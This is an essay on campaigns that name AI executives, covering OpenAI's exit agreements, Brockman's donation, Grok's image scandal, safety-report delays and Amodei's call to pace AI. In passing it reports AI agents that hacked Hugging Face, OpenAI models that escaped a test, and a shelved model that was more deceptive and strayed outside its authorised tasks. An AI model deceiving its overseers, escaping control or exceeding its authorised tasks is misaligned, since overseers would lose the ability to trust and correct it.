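Some of Anthropic's own staff backed Coxon almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two more of its safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, broadly endorsed Coxon's account. At OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution".

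These replies help a critic more than Coxon's own posts do. Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly. He said four months, though some critics say six weeks, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Hubinger runs the relevant research, so although his 10% is a personal guess, his statement that there is no plan yet describes the state of his own work.

Hubinger's reply is also relevant to the objection that Coxon could have done more good by staying at Anthropic and raising his concerns internally. Hubinger kept his job and still said publicly that the company had no plan. But he did so only after Coxon had quit, and he might never have said it so bluntly otherwise.

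#### Why 100 million people noticed

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported, and his first post had 169 million views by 13 September. X counts views, so the number of different people was probably lower, but it was still far higher than for anyone before him. Leike's posts drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million.

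The message was much the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg points to the public mood. People had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll opposed building them rapidly. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that Coxon stumbled into a "powder keg". Paddo thinks the replies mattered more, because earlier resignations had met with silence from the company and this one met with agreement. The July hacks must have helped too.

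Paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he had briefed the paper in advance. Most people with something to announce would do the same, and it doesn't make his claims less credible.

Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Campaigners should therefore be careful about treating 169 million views as proof that Coxon was more credible than Leike, who had been much more senior.

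Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders was already drafting the bill, according to paddo. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### What Amodei and his rivals did next

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei was calling for slower AI development, as many of his critics were. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in an essay. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

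In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind, and Coxon's resignation is not one of them. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face hack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as those in the hack, could take over the entire internet.

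The title echoes the July letter that Amodei had signed, and paddo notes that the essay had a coordinated launch, with four chief executives in one news cycle, which would have been difficult to arrange in four days. Coxon may have affected the date and made the audience much larger, but most of the content was probably already in preparation. Amodei could also have left Coxon out of his reasons because chief executives don't like to admit that an employee forced them to act.

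Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, to check whether the companies follow their safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The last step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

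Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk both supported Amodei the same weekend. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he also said the company need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. OpenAI's critics can quote this statement against the excuse that only the government can act. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported on 14 September that President Trump had rejected the calls for more oversight. His rejection made Amodei's second step much harder.

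Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies deciding how fast to go, but under Amodei's plan a private company would still decide, at least until governments stepped in.

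In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, replied to Amodei by name. He welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. This is a better response to a leader who agrees with his critics than another accusation of bad faith, which Amodei could easily answer by restating his agreement.

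The companies did carry out the first step to some extent, so Paddo is too harsh in saying that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluation organisation METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls them "somewhat embedded evaluators".

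Outsiders can check these changes because the evaluators publish their findings. But Coxon's complaint was about racing, and an evaluator can observe a company from the inside without slowing the race.

There has been less visible progress on the race itself. OpenAI said it would hold off on selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety efforts, which may have eased some commercial pressure. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November, the same month that it, OpenAI and Google released new models.

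At the start of that month Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The figure is awkward for Amodei, but it doesn't show whether he has kept his word, because he wrote in September that progress had sped up over the summer. Critics would need to compare Anthropic's pace in the months before the essay with its pace since.

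## Demands that one leader could meet alone

Amodei could not slow the industry by himself, but he could let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and he committed to that without waiting for a rival or a government. Campaigners who name a leader might therefore do best to ask for something the leader can grant alone. A chief executive can't easily pass such a demand to the board, as Alinsky complained that executives do, or say that competitors would have to go first.

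Six cases from 2024 to 2026 give a rough test of this idea. In two of them, an OpenAI executive did more or less what his critics wanted.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On Friday 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. According to the main passage of the report, which the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog that day (Willison, 2024), the exit agreement barred former staff for life from criticising OpenAI, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

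Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He was embarrassed that the exit documents had ever contained the threat, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

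A second story on 22 May made Altman's denial harder to believe. Vox had obtained the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Several clauses gave the company almost unlimited power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Altman had signed the documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the threat plainly. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

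The reporter also found that OpenAI had pressed people hard to sign, in two cases giving them seven days to accept a long and complex contract. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could have carried out that threat, and Altman could still have truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

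OpenAI agreed the same day to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception covered people whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. On 23 May it wrote to former employees to confirm that they would keep their vested shares whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

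Altman's apology took one day, and the change in conduct took five or six. As far as outsiders can tell, he and his executives needed nobody else's permission. OpenAI also gave up very little by dropping the terms. This did not put it at a disadvantage to rivals, and the company says it had never used the terms to cancel anyone's shares.

The publicity probably mattered, because OpenAI's team had known about the problem for a month and the company fixed most of it within a week of the first story. It is less clear whether naming Altman mattered. Vox's first story was mainly about the company's contracts, and OpenAI responded with a promise about equity. The wider release from the agreements came only when Vox was asking about documents with Altman's signature on them. But OpenAI's staff were also furious, since many of them held most of their pay in shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address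 Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had to answer questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. The second story and the concession came the same day, so the timing doesn't show whether the story or pressure from staff led to the concession.

#### Whether the change lasted

Vox had pointed out that OpenAI still had not promised to let people sell their shares if they refused to sign or criticised the company. In June OpenAI partly addressed this. Newsio (2024) reported that former employees who had joined competitors would be able to take part in tender offers on the same terms as other former employees, and that OpenAI would not enforce a clause that let it force people to sell their shares back. Current staff would still come first if too many people wanted to sell.

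Outsiders could compare these promises with an offer that December by the Japanese investor SoftBank to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former employees. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that former staff could take part, though OpenAI guaranteed them sales of only $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff. Even Dario Amodei, who had left to found a rival, appeared to qualify.

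Todor Markov's case is a better test of whether critics were safe, because he still held his OpenAI shares when he accused Altman in court and could have lost them under the old terms.

The concession fixed the contracts but did not make it safe to speak up inside OpenAI, where fear of losing their jobs could still keep employees quiet. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements could punish people for taking concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and that its policies protected such reports, according to Press Herald (2024). Two years later, OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS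 News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman's case concerns political spending, not a safety lapse. Donations of this kind are legal, and no safety promise barred him from making them. The case is relevant here because a named AI executive stopped doing something his critics objected to, and he could do so without anyone's consent, except perhaps his wife's.

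In 2025 the Brockmans agreed to give $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group supports candidates who favour the AI industry and has campaigned against those who want stricter regulation. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the couple had never made political donations close to this size.

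Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The group told the New York Times in February 2026 that the other $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much the group had distracted them, and that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The public found out on 30 September, when the Times published the message (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

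This was a change in conduct, because the money never came and super PACs have to disclose their donors. It was also incomplete, because Brockman never announced the decision and the phrase "at this time" left him free to change his mind.

OpenAI's defence had made Brockman the obvious person to name, because both he and the company described the donations as personal. Ten days before his Slack message, OpenAI published a blog post stating that no outside political group spoke for it. A critic who blamed OpenAI for the donation would have received that answer, and only Brockman could close the account.

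#### Who was pressing him

The best-documented pressure on Brockman came from his colleagues. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits them with the reversal, citing internal Slack messages. Brockman told staff that the group had become a distraction for them, which fits that account.

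Brockman had other reasons to stop. In May, before the June message, he had told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. The public had turned against AI and data centres, which was making any link with the group "almost poisonous", as Yildirim (2026) put it in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. OpenAI's reputation was also suffering. Brockman had missed the March deadline too, so he may have been having doubts well before the message.

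Some of the pressure that commentators list came too late to explain what Brockman told staff in June. In July, some of OpenAI's staff promised over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, and the Hugging Face hack became public. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. These events could still have kept Brockman from changing his mind again. The Guardrails Alliance says that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

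One campaign named Brockman without asking him for anything. *Bleeding the Future*, a website run by the organisers of the ChatGPT boycott QuitGPT, identifies him as a founder of the super PAC and calls on politicians to refuse its money. More than 50 grassroots groups have joined the campaign. If the campaign contributed to his decision, it did so by making the super PAC toxic.

The reversal had little effect on the super PAC, Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In late October it was still trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to a Reuters investigation described in an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. The investigation also contrasted the $25 million Brockman had already given with his signature on the White House safety accord. Although he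 had met the narrow demand, critics kept naming him for the earlier gift.

### Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for the "furtherance of violent activities", Newsday reported. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police and decided against it because they did not think the account showed an imminent threat, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

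David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the attack. If he was right, this was a safety lapse, but nobody can know what the police would have done with a report made eight months earlier.

Canadian leaders wanted a public apology from Altman, which only he could give. CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge* reported that he promised Eby one and that it came about a month later. Altman explained that he, Eby and the town's mayor had agreed the community needed time first. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote in the letter, which Eby posted on 24 April, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman apologizes for not alerting police*. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

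It is easy to check whether a leader has apologized, but an apology changes nothing by itself. It mattered more whether OpenAI would change its rule for referring users to the police. *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community* reports that the company said it was making its criteria more flexible and setting up direct contacts with Canadian police. OpenAI had said this by the time the letter appeared, so the apology can't have caused the changes. The deaths and the anger of the Canadian authorities are much more likely causes.

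"More flexible" is also vague. Unless OpenAI publishes its old and new criteria, or the number of accounts it refers to the police, outsiders can't tell whether the rule change means a similar user would now be reported. More referrals wouldn't necessarily be better either, since most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone, and some are writing fiction.

### The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

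In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Each man wanted the company he was protesting to halt development if the others did too, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

Trazzi made a demand that one person could meet. He asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop. Hassabis could make that statement quickly, even though he could not make his rivals agree.

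Critics on internet forums, some of them sympathetic to the cause, objected that the condition would almost certainly never be met unless the American government imposed it. They thought a promise that would never take effect would only reveal Hassabis's views. One suggested that Trazzi should have asked him to call on governments to stop everybody. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but a conditional promise might still be worth having. Each company justifies racing by pointing to the others, and that excuse would be weaker if every chief executive had promised in writing to stop when the rest did.

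The same critics objected that a hunger strike makes a villain of anyone who doesn't give in. Trazzi did not think he had portrayed Hassabis as a villain. He later released a documentary about the strike and reported that some DeepMind employees had supported it internally.

Neither Amodei nor Hassabis made the statement during the strikes. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. That was close to what Trazzi had asked for about four months earlier. But Hassabis was answering a question rather than announcing a policy, the condition now included countries, and he did not mention the strike as a reason. Trazzi evidently did not consider the matter closed, since he repeated the demand at his marches that summer.

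A year after Reichstadter sat down outside Amodei's office, Amodei had still not promised a conditional halt. In his September 2026 essay, he called only for slower progress.

### The parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. In April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) criticized the company in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointing out that this seemed to break promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. A background note by the campaign group PauseAI links to a short safety document for the model that Google had put online by 17 April, eight days after the article. The note also links to another copy from early May and a later full report.

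On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI's British branch, about the delay. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. According to TIME, they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Nolan (2025) explained in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the promise at issue was the one Google made in Seoul in 2024.

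PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) addresses Hassabis by name but accuses Google DeepMind of the breach. It does not say that Hassabis personally decided to withhold the report, which is sensible because Google reveals little about who approves a release.

The delayed report was already public by then, so the signatories focused on future releases. They wanted DeepMind to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to publish a specific timetable for the safety reports on all later models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

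Hassabis could probably have granted this, perhaps after consulting Pichai. A timetable would have been less disruptive than a pause and needed no agreement from rivals. Yet Google does not appear to have published one. The number of parliamentarians who have signed has risen only to 63. The letter could not force a response, because its signatories were individual members of both houses and Britain had no law that required the report.

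A timetable may also have been harder for Google to agree to than it looks. If Google had promised to publish a report on the day of each release, a late report would have forced it to delay the launch or publicly break another promise. Executives can foresee this, so they prefer a vague commitment.

Google published safety documents within weeks of an article that blamed the company, whereas the letter to a named leader seems to have produced nothing outsiders can check. This makes the case for naming individuals look weaker, but the article's complaint was also easier to satisfy, because Google had presumably already run most of the tests and only had to write up the results.

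### Musk and Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of X, Musk's social media site, were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of children and pictures of real women undressed. On 2 January, a post from the Grok account acknowledged lapses in safeguards and promised to fix them urgently. The chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post was poor evidence that anyone at xAI had made any decision.

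Regulators and politicians mostly called on X and xAI, rather than Musk, to stop the images. Musk controls both companies and could have ordered this at once. Britain asked X to explain what had happened, and the media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). In California, Bonta urged xAI to act immediately.

Musk first responded by saying that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to a BBC report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Two days later Musk still insisted that Grok would refuse to produce illegal content. He seemed to blame "adversarial hacking" for the images, and defended letting adults generate partially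 nude images of imaginary people, as quoted by Newswav (2026).

X nevertheless restricted Grok. By 15 January, about two weeks after the outcry began, the company said the chatbot would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress where this is illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). It also limited image creation and editing to paying users. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

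Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge, but there was no clear change in conduct. In the Grok case, Musk's company changed its conduct even though he did not apologise. A campaigner who judged that outcry by Musk's posts would have concluded that it failed.

The change was still partial. The words "where it is illegal" left X free to allow the same images in countries that had not banned them. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) mentions reports that the feature was still available in other applications. Personal criticism of Musk explains little of the change, since X was also facing a possible fine in Britain, an investigation in California and pressure from the European Union.

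### Why the power to say yes was not enough

The leaders in these cases could have met nearly all their critics' demands, but did so only sometimes. Hassabis had more than enough authority to publish a timetable or read out a conditional promise. Leaders who can meet a demand alone may have one less excuse for refusing, but that doesn't give them a reason to agree.

The cases also can't show that a demand has to be within one leader's power, because they were all chosen for having such a demand. A fairer comparison is with calls for the whole industry to slow down, which have produced supportive essays and outside evaluators but no clear slowdown. This is some evidence for the idea, but companies would also lose far more by slowing down than by changing a contract, and that may explain the difference better than who holds the power.

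The successful demands do all involve a group that the company could not safely ignore. OpenAI's employees cared about the exit agreements because their own shares were at stake, and about Brockman's donation because it made their employer look bad. Regulators could fine X. Reichstadter, Trazzi and the parliamentarians had no comparable power over Anthropic or Google. Johnson's evidence on workplace safety is consistent with this, since employers there seemed to fear what their workers would do.

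A campaigner with a choice of demands should therefore look for one that the named person can grant and that the company's own staff or regulators also want. The demand about exit agreements met both conditions. This rule favours small demands. No public campaign against a named leader has yet won a costly safety measure, such as months of delay, and these cases give no reason to think that a well-written demand would be enough to win one.

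### Writing a demand that outsiders can check

A good demand asks for an act and says what would count as having done it. "Take safety seriously" fails because a leader can immediately claim to have met it. Senator Chuck Grassley made a much better demand in August 2024, when OpenAI was already saying that it had fixed its exit agreements. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions and, if so, for a copy of the new versions by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). A lawyer could check the copy, and the deadline would make it clear if OpenAI had failed to respond.

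A critic should name someone who has the power to meet the demand. For a model release, the safety framework may show who that is. If it doesn't, the critic can first ask the chief executive and set a date for the answer. If the demand depends on what others do, as Trazzi's did, the critic should separate out the part the leader can do now. Hassabis's spoken "I think so" didn't specify which companies had to stop, what they had to stop doing or who would confirm it. He could have signed a statement setting out those terms.

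Companies often answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked, so the wording of a demand has to rule out likely evasions. In the summer of 2024, a group of senators sent Altman numbered questions, which Senator Schatz's office published. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove other provisions that could punish critics, such as a bar on selling shares in tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question about tender offers.

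The same letter asked whether OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. The company said its 2023 pledge was for AI safety, but its critics had understood it as being for the superalignment team. A critic who wants a precise commitment of this kind should define what the percentage is measured against, what period it covers, and which work counts.

Exceptions matter as much as the main promise. OpenAI released former staff "unless" their agreements were mutual, Brockman had no plans to give more "at this time", and X blocked undressing images "where it is illegal". None of these is outrageous, and the first is arguably reasonable, since those former staff had received a promise in return. But a critic who reports the concession without the exception will overstate what the campaign won. It is better for campaigners to include in the original demand a request for a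 list of anyone or anything the change will not cover.

Before publishing, the critic should find out what the company already does and save dated copies of the relevant documents. Otherwise a campaign can ask for something that has already happened, or take credit for it. PauseAI avoided this by listing the successive versions of Google's safety documents, which showed readers that the signatories were asking about future models.

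Someone also has to be able to check whether the leader has complied. Former employees could see whether OpenAI's letter had reached them, official disclosures show who paid a super PAC, and anyone with an account could try Grok's image tool. There is no similar way to check OpenAI's rule for referring accounts to the police. A demand that provided one might read: "By 1 March, publish the criteria you use to decide when to report an account to the police, and then publish every three months how many accounts you reported in each country." These totals would not expose any user, and a journalist could tell on 2 March whether Altman had published the criteria.

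A specific demand is useful even when the company refuses it. On 10 August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the hacks by OpenAI's models and asked for the logs, the technical records of what the models had done. OpenAI sent a long reply on 31 August that referred to a conference presentation. Two days later, Casar (2026) could answer in one sentence: "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked." If he had asked only for more openness, OpenAI could have pointed to the presentation and claimed it had complied.

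The critic should also decide in advance how to respond if the leader does only part of what was asked. Ofcom's reply to X is a good model because it acknowledged the new restrictions and said in the same statement that it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. Leaders have less reason to make concessions if they expect the same criticism either way.

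## Criticism that names only the company

To judge whether naming a leader adds anything, a critic needs to know what criticism of the company alone achieves. Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that such criticism can have some effect. Critics have also graded companies on their promises, accused them of breaking the law and collected signatures against them. The companies often responded, and sometimes later did part of what the critics wanted, although it is usually hard to say why.

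### Grades and trackers

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators straight from the White House commitments. For example, they turned the commitment on social harms into four questions about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

The score counted only a company's own publications, not leaks or press reports, so a company could raise it just by publishing more. That suits a campaigner, since a demand that is easy to meet is more likely to succeed, but a higher score wouldn't prove that the company had become safer. A company might also have a good reason to accept a low score, because describing exactly how it protects its model weights could help a thief.

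The six top scorers, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Meta was among the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero meant less for some of the others, because the promise hardly applies to companies that mostly don't build models.

Someone would have to score the low scorers again on the same indicators to learn whether they later published what was missing. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because the Seoul deadline for frameworks fell in February 2025 and SB 53 took effect in 2026. The researchers suggested a simpler arrangement for future commitments, in which each company would report after six months on what it had done about each promise.

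The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index more than once, so readers can at least see whether companies' grades change. A panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade. Between the first edition, in December 2024, and the second, in July 2025, Meta went from an F to a D and xAI from a D- to a D. Anthropic had the best grade in July, a C+.

Meta and xAI had both published safety frameworks in the meantime, though xAI's was only a draft. But the Seoul deadline explains the frameworks at least as well as embarrassment over a bad grade. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, so small differences between the grades mean little.

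The Midas Project's narrower Seoul Tracker records whether each company that signed the Seoul commitments has published a framework and how well that framework meets the commitments' terms. A campaigner can do more with this than with an average grade, because it identifies a specific document that a company owes, such as the framework xAI owed for several months in 2025.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

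xAI put out its draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed without a final version. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

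Researchers at rival companies objected within days. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both blamed xAI rather than Musk, although he had presented the model himself.

On 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it, along with the final version of the company's framework. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1, released that autumn, had model cards too. Anyone could check this change in conduct, and it lasted beyond the model that had caused the complaint. The delay still mattered, because people had been using Grok 4 before outsiders could read how xAI had tested it.

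European Union regulation, rather than the critics, may deserve the credit. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August. Two days earlier, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a company to have a framework and to report on its riskiest models. Those reports go to a regulator, however, so the code explains why xAI would write such documents better than why it would publish them. Public criticism may account for the publication, but xAI could also have decided to publish because the work was already done.

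### The SB 53 complaint about Astra

The Midas Project's second accusation under SB 53, in September 2026, was harder to dispute than its first, in February, which depended on an ambiguous phrase. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of danger and to place it in one of three risk tiers for each. The four are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

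Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the major models it had released since publishing the framework in May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had put Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project said the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so nothing replaced the missing tier for that risk. The gap was awkward for OpenAI because its own models had escaped from a test two months earlier.

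Under SB 53, companies write their own rules, and Tyler Johnston relied on this in his criticism. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he told Fortune. A company can hardly complain that rules it wrote are unreasonable. If those rules require a rating and the company leaves it blank, a critic can fault the company without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks. A missing tier may not violate that requirement if the newer document merely describes what OpenAI does, but the requirement would have little effect if a company could call its framework a description whenever it failed to follow it.

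Two weeks after the complaint, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

The shelving doesn't show that the Midas Project's complaint worked. Straying outside authorised tasks is roughly the behaviour a loss-of-control rating should cover, but the complaint was about missing ratings, and OpenAI attributed the shelving to its own test results. It could have shelved the model without publishing any tiers, or published all four and released it anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is a better test. If OpenAI has changed its practice, the model's system card should give a tier for each danger.

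### The OpenAI Report Card

A year after OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware over its restructuring, campaigners graded how well the company had kept it in the *OpenAI Report Card*. Most of the report card is about the organisation, and its best material compares what the agreement required with what OpenAI did.

The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Of its eleven directors, only Christiano and Zico Kolter are not also on the company's board. The Report Card grants that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirement but not its intent, and suggests that the timing looked like public relations after the Hugging Face hack.

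The agreement alone explains why OpenAI appointed somebody. Criticism after the hack might explain why it chose a safety researcher, when its two other new directors that summer came from banking and finance. That would be a modest achievement for the critics, but it would matter if Christiano turns out to have influence.

The Report Card is less careful about OpenAI's safety teams. It counts four that the company has dissolved in roughly two years. The fourth is the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies disbanding. A critic can dispute the denial but should mention it, because otherwise the company can use the contested case to discredit the other three.

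The document also names people, so its criticism isn't purely of the company. It lists Altman's personal stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, an energy company that has been discussing a power deal with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. A critic could hardly describe these conflicts of interest without naming the people who have them.

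If OpenAI now changes its board or its conflict-of-interest rules, the Report Card will be one of many possible causes. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Amodei answers Nathan Calvin

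Criticism of a company can still get a personal answer from its leader. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, and many people who work on AI safety disliked the bill. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on X on 19 October that Anthropic's response to its critics missed the point. Two days later Amodei replied to him in a long post. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post soon had more than 800,000 views.

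Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out in order. Four concerned its efforts to build AI faster, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and the use of its model Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned its safety rules. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and had written a second, weaker framework that doesn't restrict how it uses models internally.

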